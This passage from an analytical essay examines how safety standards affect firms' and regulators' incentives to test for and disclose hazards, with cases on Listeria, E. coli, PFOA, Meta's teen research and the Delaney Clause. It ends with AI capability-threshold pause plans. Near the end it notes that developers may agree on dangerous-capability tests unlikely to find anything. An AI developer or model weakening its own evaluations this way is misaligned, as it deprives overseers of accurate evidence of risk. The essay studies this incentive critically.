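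The rule rewards prevention more than testing. A plant that adds a second control can stop testing its surfaces and may know less about them, but its food is probably safer. Researchers would need data on how often similar plants swab the surfaces that touch food to compare how the two agencies' policies affect testing, but neither policy required companies to publish those data.

### Evidence that plants avoid finding *Listeria*

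Many people in the food industry believe that zero tolerance discourages testing. At an FDA meeting in August 2026, Sanjay Gummalla of the American Frozen Food Institute, a trade association, warned that pushing for zero findings leads companies to find nothing. Martin Wiedmann, a food scientist at Cornell University, told the meeting that if regulators overreact to simple positives, plants "will sample to not find". *Consequences of Listeria monocytogenes zero tolerance/Not Detected in 25g policy*, by the Chilled Food Association, a British trade group, asserts that American companies routinely avoid testing for *Listeria monocytogenes* and that some buyers and sellers agree not to test ingredients.

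These are opinions, and the trade groups have an interest in looser rules. Wiedmann also described a small plant that took about 300 swabs a year without finding *Listeria*. When researchers took 50 swabs there, they found it in three. If each of the plant's swabs had had the same 6 percent chance of finding *Listeria*, the chance of 300 negatives in a row would have been about one in 100 million. Even with a 1 percent chance per swab, it would have been only 5 percent. The plant was almost certainly swabbing the wrong places, or at the wrong times. It may have done so deliberately, or its staff may have known less than the researchers about where to find *Listeria*.

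Surveys cover more plants but provide less direct evidence. Magdovitz's *Prevalence of Listeria spp. and Listeria monocytogenes in Frozen Food Manufacturing Environments* reports on a questionnaire sent to 150 contacts in the American frozen-food industry, which received 46 responses. Plants mostly looked for *Listeria* on floors, drains and other surfaces that do not touch food. On food-contact surfaces, they more often used general cleanliness tests, which do not show whether *Listeria* is present. Forty-seven percent of those who answered the question about finished products did not test them for *Listeria*.

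Avoidance would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Some cleanliness tests give results quickly enough to use before a shift starts, while *Listeria* tests take days. Sixty-one percent of respondents said their products were not ready to eat, so they had less reason to test them for *Listeria*. Forty-four percent did test finished products for *Listeria monocytogenes*, which contradicts the British trade group's claim that American companies routinely avoid such testing. Magdovitz says zero tolerance may lead plants to test less, but cites an earlier review for this and did not measure it.

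The survey team asked companies for their actual swab results, but few agreed, so the researchers designed a system to hide where the data came from. Companies sent their results on unnamed thumb drives to lawyers, who removed identifying details. Two researchers replaced the companies' codes in turn, and the team destroyed the paper records that linked the codes. More companies then took part, and 27 plants supplied 42,799 results covering six months to a year. All the results came from surfaces that do not touch food, because the researchers asked only about those.

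The companies' caution shows that they feared what regulators or the public might do with the data, but not that they had avoided testing. Each plant had supplied nearly 1,600 results on average, and some plants found *Listeria* in as many as 12.6 percent of routine swab samples. Plants do look for *Listeria* where finding it has few consequences for them. It is much less clear how hard they look on food-contact surfaces, where a positive result has the most serious consequences.

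Illness has not risen under zero tolerance. According to FSIS, the rate of listeriosis fell by 44 percent between 1989 and 1993, when the two agencies were emphasising the new standard and working with plants to improve their procedures. The evidence does not separate the effects of the standard and the better procedures, but companies might not have improved them as quickly without the standard. The rate has been roughly stable for the past two decades, although the population has aged. FDA researchers inferred from this that exposure to the bacterium fell by about 16 percent.

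### Europe's limit of 100 per gram

European Union law allows up to 100 *Listeria monocytogenes* bacteria per gram in some ready-to-eat foods. These are mainly foods in which the bacterium cannot grow, or whose maker can show that levels will stay below the limit until the end of the shelf life. If the maker cannot show this, the law allows none in 25 grams. European companies therefore have a reason to study how *Listeria* behaves in their products, since good evidence can get them a looser limit.

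Until recently, the stricter standard of none in 25 grams applied only while the food was under the manufacturer's control. Once it was in a shop, the limit was 100 per gram, even if nobody had shown that the bacteria would stay below it. *What is Listeria monocytogenes*, by the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI), calls this a legislative gap. A new regulation closed it on July 1, 2026, according to FSAI's *New European Commission guidance issued to support food businesses* (2026). bioMérieux, which sells laboratory tests, tells its customers that foods without such evidence must now meet the stricter standard throughout their shelf life.

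The British trade group argues that the 100-per-gram limit lets companies search for *Listeria* without fear. Illness rates do not show whether this makes food safer. European health agencies counted 2,952 cases in the European Union in 2023, or about 0.66 per 100,000 people, while the American rate for 2025 was about 0.35. But Europeans eat different foods, their population is older, and the two systems may count cases differently.

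Researchers have better evidence on how dangerous small numbers of *Listeria* are. A person who eats 100 grams of food at the European limit takes in 10,000 bacteria. In a 2015 FDA model, servings with 10,000 or fewer made up 99.96 percent of contaminated servings but caused only about 3.5 percent of American listeriosis cases. That same year, investigators linked ice cream to ten cases and three deaths. About 15 million contaminated servings had reached consumers, roughly 1.5 million for each known case.

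The ice cream also shows the limit's weakness. Tests found between 0.15 and 7.1 bacteria per gram, so it would have met the European standard. Some patients had drunk it in milkshakes. The risk to most people was tiny, but the same dose can be hundreds or thousands of times riskier for pregnant women and people with certain cancers than for a healthy adult.

FDA had considered a limit of 100 *Listeria* bacteria per gram for foods in which they cannot grow. FDA (2008) drafted an enforcement policy that treated these foods separately. After the ice cream outbreak, the agency began to doubt that moving away from zero tolerance would protect the most vulnerable people.

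### Why five clean samples prove little

A strict standard protects people only if someone takes enough samples. If 1 percent of the units in a batch are contaminated, five random samples will all be clean about 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵), and the batch will pass. With sixty samples, it will still pass about 55 percent of the time.

At the 2026 meeting, the food scientist Donald Schaffner of Rutgers University pointed out that a plan that tests many samples and tolerates a very low-level positive can protect people better than a plan that tests few. The table shows how often a contaminated batch would pass under three simplified plans, which count positive samples and ignore how many bacteria each contains.

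| Contaminated units | 5 samples, none may be positive | 60 samples, none may be positive | 60 samples, one may be positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| 5 percent | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| 10 percent | 59% | 0.2% | 1% |

A sampling plan that allows one positive in sixty samples is stricter in practice than one that allows none in five. Schaffner suggested that regulators could drop the penalty for finding very low levels of *Listeria*, so that companies would test more and clean up sooner. Nobody at the meeting reported a trial of this idea. Other experts cautioned that dose models cannot identify a level that is safe for everyone.

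### *E. coli* in ground beef

In late 1992 and early 1993, hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. The cause was *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that lives in the guts of cattle and can destroy people's kidneys. In September 1994 the head of FSIS, Michael Taylor, announced that raw ground beef containing any of it was adulterated. The agency had never applied this standard to bacteria in raw meat. Trade groups sued, but a federal court in Texas upheld the policy that December.

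FSIS also began testing ground beef from plants and shops. The new policy did not require companies to test, and they had reasons not to. A grinder typically mixes beef trimmings from several slaughterhouses. If it tests each delivery and finds *E. coli*, the slaughterhouse may have to recall other meat it produced that day. If the grinder tests only the finished mixture, tracing the bacteria to a supplier is much harder.

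Michael Moss reported in *The New York Times* in October 2009 that many large slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders who agreed not to test their deliveries. The head of food safety at Costco, which tested trimmings before grinding them, told Moss that the meat company Tyson would not supply Costco because of these tests. Tyson responded that it did not and could not prohibit customers from testing, and that a second test was unnecessary because it already tested its trimmings. Moss's evidence came from interviews and company records, so it does not show how common such agreements were. But it suggests that 15 years of zero tolerance had not removed the incentive to avoid detecting contamination.

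But by then, large beef companies were doing a lot of their own testing. A common method is to cut 60 thin slices from a batch of trimmings weighing up to 10,000 pounds, test them for *E. coli*, and hold the batch until the result arrives. Companies can send a contaminated batch to be cooked, which kills the bacteria, so they don't have to lose its whole value. Many slaughterhouses also began to wash carcasses with hot water or acid. The 2013 rule extended the practice of holding meat until results arrive to all raw beef that FSIS tests for *E. coli* O157:H7.

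Contamination of ground beef with *E. coli* O157:H7 fell sharply after 2002. FSIS found the bacterium in less than 0.1 percent of its samples in the mid-1990s and in 0.84 percent in 2001. Much of this apparent increase came from better detection, because the agency had raised its sample size from 25 grams to 325 and adopted a more sensitive method. The share was 0.78 percent in 2002, then fell to 0.30 percent in 2003 and 0.17 percent in 2004. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the rate of human infection was 42 percent lower in 2004 than in 1996–1998, and 44 percent lower in 2010.

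The 1994 decision does not explain all of the improvement. The clearest fall in contamination came eight years later, after the meat company ConAgra recalled about 19 million pounds of beef in July 2002 and FSIS ordered beef plants to reassess their safety plans that October. People also catch this type of *E. coli* from leafy vegetables, unpasteurised milk and animals, so changes in beef explain only part of the trend in illness. The rate of infection with *Salmonella*, which the government did not ban from raw meat, did not fall between the late 1990s and 2010. This is only a rough comparison, because much *Salmonella* infection comes from eggs, poultry and vegetables, which beef plants do not control.

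Still, the decision probably contributed a good deal. It gave the 2002 order much of its force, because FSIS could keep contaminated ground beef off the market. Testing by outsiders also mattered. FSIS took its own samples, and from 1996 health laboratories compared the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from patients and food, which made it easier to trace an outbreak to a particular plant. Because outsiders were more likely to find *E. coli*, a company was better off finding it before shipping the meat.

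### Testing until a sample is clean

A company that tests can still avoid the consequences of a positive result by repeating the test until it gets the result it wants. Bacteria are rarely spread evenly through food, so one sample may contain them while the next does not. Suppose one in five samples from a contaminated batch of peanut paste tests positive. After a positive result, a second sample has an 80 percent chance of testing negative. If the company may take up to three more samples after the first positive and ship the batch as soon as one tests negative, it can ship 99 percent of the time. Extra samples improve detection only if a single positive result is enough to reject the batch.

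The Peanut Corporation of America disregarded positive tests for *Salmonella* at its plant in Blakely, Georgia. In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* in peanut products from the plant made 714 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. FDA inspectors found that the company had shipped products about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008 after its own tests had detected *Salmonella* in them. In some cases a later sample had come back clean, and in others the company did not wait for another result. According to testimony to a House committee in 2009, it also stopped using one laboratory that had reported high counts of other bacteria.

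Customers of Peanut Corporation of America often required a certificate showing that a batch had passed, so the company could not just stop testing. Prosecutors showed that it sent out false certificates, some of them for batches it had never tested. A jury convicted its president, Stewart Parnell, in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison the following year. Because the case involved fraud, it is weak evidence of how honest companies behave. But it shows that requiring a clean certificate does not ensure a safe product if the seller decides which results count.

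Plants and laboratories can have legitimate reasons to test again. A quick screening test can react to something harmless, and a laboratory can check this by testing the same sample with a slower method. A clean result from a different sample does not cancel the first. Plants also need to swab a surface again after cleaning it, to check that the cleaning worked. In the frozen-food data, these follow-up swabs tested positive for *Listeria* more often than routine ones did, which suggests that one cleaning was often not enough. At the 2026 meeting, Casey Gallimore of the Meat Institute, a trade association, warned against cleaning and retesting only until a negative appears, instead of looking for where the bacteria are living.

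### *Listeria* and *Salmonella* policy in 2026

FDA has not finished the *Listeria* guidance it drafted in 2017. In *Key Questions for 2026 Listeria monocytogenes Public Meeting and Docket*, FDA treats the draft as a starting point and asks what else companies could do voluntarily. It also notes that several recent outbreaks came from ice cream, and that in one of them 99.4 percent of the samples contained *Listeria*.

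The frozen-food industry wants a looser standard for foods in which *Listeria* cannot grow. The American Frozen Food Institute's *Creating a Science-Based Policy for Listeria* asks Congress to stop FDA from issuing new *Listeria* rules for manufacturers until the agency has considered newer science and supported a trial of different sampling methods in plants that make such foods. The trial could produce the evidence that the debate lacks, especially if it compared how often plants swabbed food-contact surfaces before and after the sampling methods changed. But the industry would help design the trial, and it has an interest in results that support a looser standard.

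FSIS is becoming stricter. In 2024, deli meat from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused a deadly *Listeria* outbreak. Inspectors had repeatedly recorded violations there that the company did not resolve. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that inspectors will take four swabs whenever they sample ready-to-eat food, two from surfaces that touch food and two from surfaces that do not. FSIS plans to introduce this nationwide between January and March 2027. It has not published the results of its pilot in three districts.

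A plant that avoids swabbing its slicers can no longer assume that nobody else will swab them. How this affects plants' own testing will depend partly on how FSIS responds to a positive result. Stevens, a lawyer for food companies, writes in *FSIS Listeria control continues to tighten* (2026) that inspectors already respond more severely when plants find harmless *Listeria* species on surfaces that touch food, although the rules have not changed. This is one lawyer's impression, but if he is right, FSIS is weakening the feature of its 2003 rule that limited the consequences of a first positive.

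FSIS does not generally treat *Salmonella* as an adulterant in raw chicken, because cooking kills it. In August 2024 it proposed to ban the sale of raw chicken and ground turkey that contained at least 10 *Salmonella* bacteria per gram and any detectable amount of certain dangerous types. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

A narrower measure covers raw breaded, stuffed chicken, which can look cooked. In 2024 FSIS declared these products adulterated if their chicken component contained one or more *Salmonella* bacteria per gram. It planned to begin testing in 2025 but postponed it, and the delay is now indefinite, according to a headline in Quality Assurance Magazine. Beach (2026) writes in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* that the Department of Agriculture now considers the test methods it had approved unsatisfactory because they give false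 positives. Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, calls the delay unfounded and has asked for the evidence.

If the methods often reject safe chicken, there is good reason to fix them before using them. Until then, a company that makes these products faces few consequences for *Salmonella* in its chicken unless it runs its own tests or its customers fall ill.

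## Hazard findings that firms and regulators hold back

The Peanut Corporation of America found *Salmonella* in its own products and shipped them anyway. A company that withholds a bad result can avoid the same losses as one that never tests. Regulators sometimes hold back findings too, either by not publishing good evidence of a hazard or by not drawing the official conclusion that would lead to a ban.

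### Ignorance, deliberate ignorance and concealment

Suppose a solvent causes liver tumours in rats. The manufacturer is honestly ignorant if it has no reason to suspect this. If its managers see worrying signs in a short study and cancel the longer one to avoid learning more, they are deliberately ignorant. If they run the longer study, see the tumours and withhold the report, they are concealing a hazard. The solvent is equally dangerous in all three cases, but the law treats the companies very differently.

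Courts deal with deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which comes mainly from criminal law. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Charles Jewell, who had driven into the United States from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. Jewell said he hadn't known what was in it. The court held that a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth can count as knowing it.

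The Supreme Court set out the modern test for wilful blindness in 2011, in the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. A person is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court treated the company as if it had known it was infringing a patent.

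The legal test for wilful blindness would catch few companies that avoid safety tests. It requires a high probability of a hazard, and the Court said that merely knowing of a substantial risk is not enough. In the earlier model of the firm's decision, the product had a 10 percent chance of being hazardous, which made a safety test well worth running for society but is far from a high probability. The legal test also requires deliberate steps, so a company that cancels a study halfway is easier to accuse than one that never starts. The doctrine only helps to prove knowledge where knowledge already matters in law, and it does not oblige anyone to run safety tests.

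### The duty to report substantial risks

Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company's duty to report depends on what it knows. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA's guidance warns companies not to wait for conclusive proof. A company does not have to report information that it knows EPA has already received.

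The guidance also treats a company as having obtained any information that a prudent person in its position would have known, so a manager cannot escape the duty by leaving a report unread. But the duty does not apply to a company that runs no study.

By 1991 EPA believed companies were withholding many studies they should have reported, and it offered them a deal called the Compliance Audit Program. A company that joined would search its files, give EPA the unreported studies it found, and pay $15,000 for each study of effects in people and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million in total. Without the deal, the maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day of a violation, or about $9 million for a single study that was a year late.

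More than 120 companies joined and sent EPA more than 10,000 studies and reports. They paid about $22 million in all. The law had required companies to submit such documents for 14 years, but they submitted these only after they were offered leniency.

The total overstates how many studies companies had knowingly hidden, though some had surely concealed hazards. At $6,000 per study, a company reached the $1 million cap after 167 studies and could submit thousands more at no extra cost, so a cautious company would hand over anything that might count. Companies had also disagreed with EPA about what made a risk "substantial", and the agency published a longer guide to the rule that same year.

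Before the audit, some gaps in the public record may have existed because firms had tested chemicals without reporting the results. The audit made thousands of studies public. When Roe and colleagues asked two manufacturers about 17 chemicals afterwards, in 1997, they found few private studies that were missing from the public record.

Regulators can also leave reports unpublished. EPA normally posts section 8(e) reports online, but it published almost none of the more than 1,200 it received between January 2019 and late 2021. It blamed a lack of resources and resumed posting in early 2022.

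### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont's handling of the chemical PFOA, also called C8, led to the best-known case under section 8(e). From 1951 the company used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA hardly breaks down in nature and stays in human blood for years.

In 1981, DuPont's PFOA supplier, 3M, told the company that the chemical had been linked to eye defects in rat fetuses. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and learned that PFOA had passed from a mother to her fetus. In 1984 it found PFOA in tap water outside the plant. By 1991 it knew that some local water exceeded its own safety guideline of one part per billion. DuPont did not give EPA the blood result or the water results.

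Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's files through a lawsuit, sent this evidence to EPA in March 2001. The agency had not discovered any of it through its own inspections. Wagner and Will Walker wrote in Undark that uncovering it took a farmer whose livestock were dying, a relentless lawyer and some luck.

EPA filed a complaint in July 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, which EPA called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. DuPont did not admit breaking the law and maintained that it had not been required to report.

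The two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence of risk. A chemical that crosses the placenta has reached the fetus, but this does not prove it caused harm. EPA's case was much stronger when it combined the blood result with the defects in rats. A company that considers each piece of evidence separately can more easily persuade itself that it has nothing to report.

The $16.5 million penalty was less than 1 percent of DuPont's profit for 2005. It works out to about $825,000 a year over the 20 years between the blood test and Bilott's letter. A company that expected such a small and late penalty would have had little financial reason to report.

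The health evidence eventually cost DuPont much more than the penalty. To settle a class action over the water, it agreed to pay for an independent panel of epidemiologists, and about 69,000 people supplied blood samples or health information. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its spinoff Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits. Wagner had argued in 1997 that research exposes a manufacturer to lawsuits that would otherwise fail. The PFOA settlements fit that argument, although this research came from a court settlement and DuPont could not control the findings.

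### Spending to discredit public research

A company that stays silent about its product may still face bad results from a university or a government laboratory. Wagner argued in 2004 that when the stakes are high, companies avoid producing incriminating evidence and also spend money to discredit public research. She compared them to farmers sharing a pasture who know better than anyone how many cattle they graze but will not say, and who insist that the cattle are fertilising the land.

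This spending can be profitable. Suppose a ban would cost a company $100 million and an independent study raises the chance of a ban to 60 percent. A critique that lowers the chance to 40 percent is then worth $20 million to the company, enough to have paid for at least five animal cancer studies at mid-1990s prices.

According to Undark, a manufacturer can pay scientists it chooses to study a chemical while keeping the right to control the study's design, interpretation and publication. It can also hire scientists to attack independent studies. Wagner and Walker wrote that the manufacturer faces no penalty as long as it commits no outright fraud.

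In 1979 the researcher Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for lead companies accused him of scientific misconduct. A University of Pittsburgh panel cleared him the following year, and later research supported his main finding.

But a company that criticises a study may be right. For example, scientists came to doubt the early evidence against the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, and its manufacturer had good reason to dispute it. Wagner proposed penalties for inappropriately generating controversy about public research, but these could also discourage honest criticism, because a regulator would have to judge a critic's motives. She also proposed penalties for concealing health and safety information, which would not require this judgement.

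### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces thousands of lawsuits, but no rule would automatically ban its products if it found that they harmed teenagers. Its internal documents are therefore evidence of how the fear of liability alone can affect research.

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta alleged the company shut down the research because of this result. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. This objection has some merit, because people in such a study know they have given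 up Facebook and may expect to feel better. But a company that wanted the answer could have designed a better study.

Other documents suggest that Meta's lawyers intervened directly. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams examined four of them, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, in a case brought by the District of Columbia. Her ruling, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, describes what the researchers told one another about the lawyers' advice. Two concerned advice to remove the parts of studies that showed Meta knew teenagers were especially vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third described efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

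Conversations between a lawyer and a client are normally privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit may not see them. The privilege does not cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud, and Williams, a D.C. Superior Court judge, also applied this exception to other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but said in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had in fact acted on the advice.

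Meta replied that these were routine discussions between lawyers and clients, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objected that the ruling expanded the exception. According to the U.S. Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026), the District's highest court declined to overturn the ruling in July 2026, but only because the judge had made no "clear and indisputable" error, which is a much weaker conclusion than that she was right.

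A federal magistrate judge in California took the opposite view of similar material. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to messages with lawyers who had urged changes to a set of slides, but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of the slides.

The slides came up again at a federal trial in August 2026, in which 29 states accused Meta of deceiving the public about safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the states see a full July 2023 chat among Instagram employees. She ruled that the lawyers had been giving business advice, which is not privileged, so she could order disclosure without finding fraud. MLex (2026) reported that the lawyers had removed figures showing that teenagers saw bullying, self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder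 content at 2.5 times. They had also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say they "care deeply" about it.

One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She also passed on an in-house lawyer's instruction to make sure the slides created no "litigation exposure risk" for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Another employee mentioned the need to avoid more "facebook files", a reference to newspaper articles based on research that a former employee had leaked in 2021.

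Mosseri testified that he had not known about the chat and had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said the team had taken the material the lawyers cut and moved it to a later part of the presentation. He added that the meeting had led to new protections for teenagers, which Instagram launched in 2024.

This is better evidence of what the lawyers wanted executives to see than of what Meta chose to study. The company had collected the figures, and by Fogu's account the executives' decision was protective. But if the editing worked as the employee suspected, Mosseri could have truthfully testified that he did not know the figures. Wilful blindness would not easily apply to him either, because the doctrine requires that he himself suspected the truth and took steps to avoid it, and a large company can keep its leaders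 ignorant without any of them asking for it.

Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety measures to end the trial and resolve claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

Lozano (2026), in *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions*, reports that the judge in the lawsuits by families and school districts ordered Meta to reconsider its claims of privilege over documents. The plaintiffs say that by mid-November Meta had reversed about 93 percent of the claims it had reviewed, and they want the court to penalise the company. Meta says that its lawyers acted in good faith. The judge will hear arguments on December 14, 2026. If Meta did claim privilege far too often, that would show that it withheld documents from the plaintiffs, but not that it stopped research.

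Meta may also have tried to discredit a critic. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes documents that include a company goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health. Some academics already disagreed with Haidt for scientific reasons, so their criticism is not evidence that the plan succeeded.

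Meta's best argument for secrecy is that outsiders misread internal research. A senior analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user studies because, after a 2021 leak, he had seen how such work could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Small surveys and rough drafts are easy to misuse in court. But a company that expects every study to become evidence against it has more reason to keep results private and to do fewer studies.

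### Why officials hesitate to make a finding

A regulator does not lose sales when it bans a product, but officials may still dislike the consequences of a ban. Suppose a food dye would do $500 million of harm if it causes cancer in people, and banning it would cost the public $100 million whether or not it does. An official who weighs these amounts will support a ban if the chance that the dye causes cancer is above 20 percent. If the harm would be only $20 million, the official will oppose a ban even when it is certain that the dye causes cancer.

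The Delaney Clause does not let regulators weigh an additive's benefits against its cancer risk. An official who thinks a ban would be foolish can prevent it only by not finding that the additive causes cancer, delaying that finding, or interpreting the law so that the finding does not count. Officials who propose a ban also risk a public backlash, as the FDA learned when Congress stopped it from banning saccharin.

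The Johnson memorandum of 1972 may be an example of officials suppressing inconvenient evidence. Klemens Johnson, who had directed a review division in FDA's Bureau of Veterinary Medicine, wrote the 36-page memorandum criticising how the agency checked meat for drug residues. He also compiled the list of 19 possibly carcinogenic animal drugs that had no adequate detection method. According to Merrill, the bureau's director tried to recall and suppress every copy of the memorandum, which led to a congressional investigation.

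If Johnson was right, the DES proviso might not have protected these drugs, and FDA might have had to withdraw up to 19 of them. That gave the bureau a strong reason to withhold the list, but the director may also have been protecting the bureau's reputation or have thought Johnson was wrong. Whatever the motive, trying to recall every copy is hard to defend as scientific judgment, because it prevents other scientists from checking the claim.

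### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

FDA was much more open about two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which manufacturers used in cosmetics and drugs for the skin. Both had been on the provisional list since 1960, and later studies found that they caused tumours in animals that ate them. FDA admitted that in the past it would probably have removed such a dye from the list without further discussion, but it approved both in August 1986.

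According to Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, the agency reasoned that people put small amounts of the dyes on their skin and absorb very little. From the animal results, FDA estimated that the lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans alive at the time had used the dyes for life, Orange No. 17 would most likely have caused no cancers, and Red No. 19 at most about 27 over some 70 years.

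The FDA concluded that the dyes met the general standard of safety. To get past the Delaney Clause, it relied on the principle of *de minimis*, which lets an agency overlook trivial matters. A federal appeals court had said in an earlier case that agencies usually have this power unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid".

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, decided on October 23, 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the risks were trivial. It cited an estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. The risk from Red No. 19 was about a ninth as large. But the court ruled, somewhat reluctantly, that Congress had been extraordinarily rigid about colours that cause cancer, and that FDA had no power to make an exception.

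FDA also argued that the dyes did not "induce cancer" within the meaning of the clause, because the animal studies implied such a small risk. The court rejected this argument too, since FDA had already found that the dyes caused cancer in animals in the ordinary sense of the words. The agency banned both dyes in 1988.

EPA lost a similar case over pesticides. It had allowed small residues of benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin in processed food because it considered the risk negligible, although all four had caused cancer in animals. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals court in California held that the Delaney Clause for food additives allowed no exception for negligible risks and that only Congress could create one. In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a reasonable certainty of no harm.

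These rulings removed the most transparent way to avoid a ban, which was to announce that a substance causes cancer in animals and then explain why the agency would allow it anyway. An agency could still decide that the evidence of cancer was too weak, that a substance was not legally an additive, or that another study was needed. Outsiders find such decisions harder to challenge than an openly stated exception. The rulings may therefore have made agencies more cautious about finding that a substance causes cancer, although neither case shows that FDA or EPA afterwards changed how it interpreted any study.

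### The defence of FDA's judgment

Merrill wrote that advances in science had given officials "irresistible incentives to reinterpret or ignore" the clause's literal instructions. Detection methods had improved, and more thorough animal studies were finding more carcinogens, including some in products people had used for decades. Scientists had also come to think that man-made additives contributed less to cancer than overall diet did.

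FDA could say in its defence that Congress had left the scientific question to its experts. In 1958 the department that oversaw FDA dropped its objection to Delaney's amendment only after he agreed to wording that confirmed the agency's discretion in interpreting animal tests. The agency needs that discretion because the evidence is often ambiguous. Pathologists have to examine tissue from hundreds of animals, decide which growths are tumours and which of those are malignant, and compare the treated and untreated groups. An agency that treated every positive result as a finding that the substance causes cancer would ban harmless products.

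FDA also pointed to a 1960 Senate debate in which Senator Jacob Javits obtained an assurance that the agency would apply the colour clause with a "rule of reason". A federal appeals court had already let the agency read the clause more narrowly in 1984. It upheld FDA's approval of the dye Green No. 5, which contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

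This defence is strongest when officials doubt that a substance causes cancer in animals at all. It does not fit Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, because FDA accepted that both cause cancer in animals. The agency was judging how much risk was acceptable, which Congress had already decided. In 1960 Flemming, the cabinet secretary, had told a House committee that the agency had no scientific basis for seeking power to approve any carcinogenic colour. He promised that it would return to Congress if science provided one, but in 1986 FDA reinterpreted the law instead.

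As Merrill acknowledged, FDA's decision may still have been good policy if one trusts its methods for estimating small risks. FDA also published the tumour findings, its risk estimates and its legal argument, which gave Public Citizen what it needed to sue. If the bureau director had succeeded in recalling Johnson's memorandum, outsiders would have had nothing to contest.

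## AI rules under which a finding could stop work

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union automatically bans an AI model because a test found a dangerous capability. One American bill comes close, and several developers have promised to delay or halt work if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a policy or law requires some action. The trigger may be a capability that someone finds, one the developer cannot rule out, a danger the developer knows about, or building a certain kind of system.

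### Coordinated pausing and if-then commitments

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Coordinated Pausing*, a plan under which one failed test would pause some work at several companies. Under the plan, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and add safeguards, and the companies resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

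The plan has four versions. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of all the companies that have agreed to pause. In the last, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

According to the paper's summary, the main obstacle is antitrust law, because competitors who agree to stop work together may be breaking it. The summary does not discuss whether developers would test less, but the plan could encourage or discourage testing. A joint pause should hurt a developer less than pausing alone, since its rivals stop too and cannot overtake it.

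Skipping a test also protects a developer less when its rivals' failures can halt it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing their tests in a given year, and any failure halts all five. If all five test, the chance of a joint pause is 41 percent. If one skips its tests, the chance falls only to 34 percent. Under a rule that halted only the developer that failed, skipping would cut its risk of a halt from 10 percent to zero. But because a joint pause also halts the other four, developers as a group have more reason to agree on tests that are unlikely to find anything.

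A 2024 essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a more flexible idea, the if-then commitment. Under this commitment, a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development if it needs time to build them.

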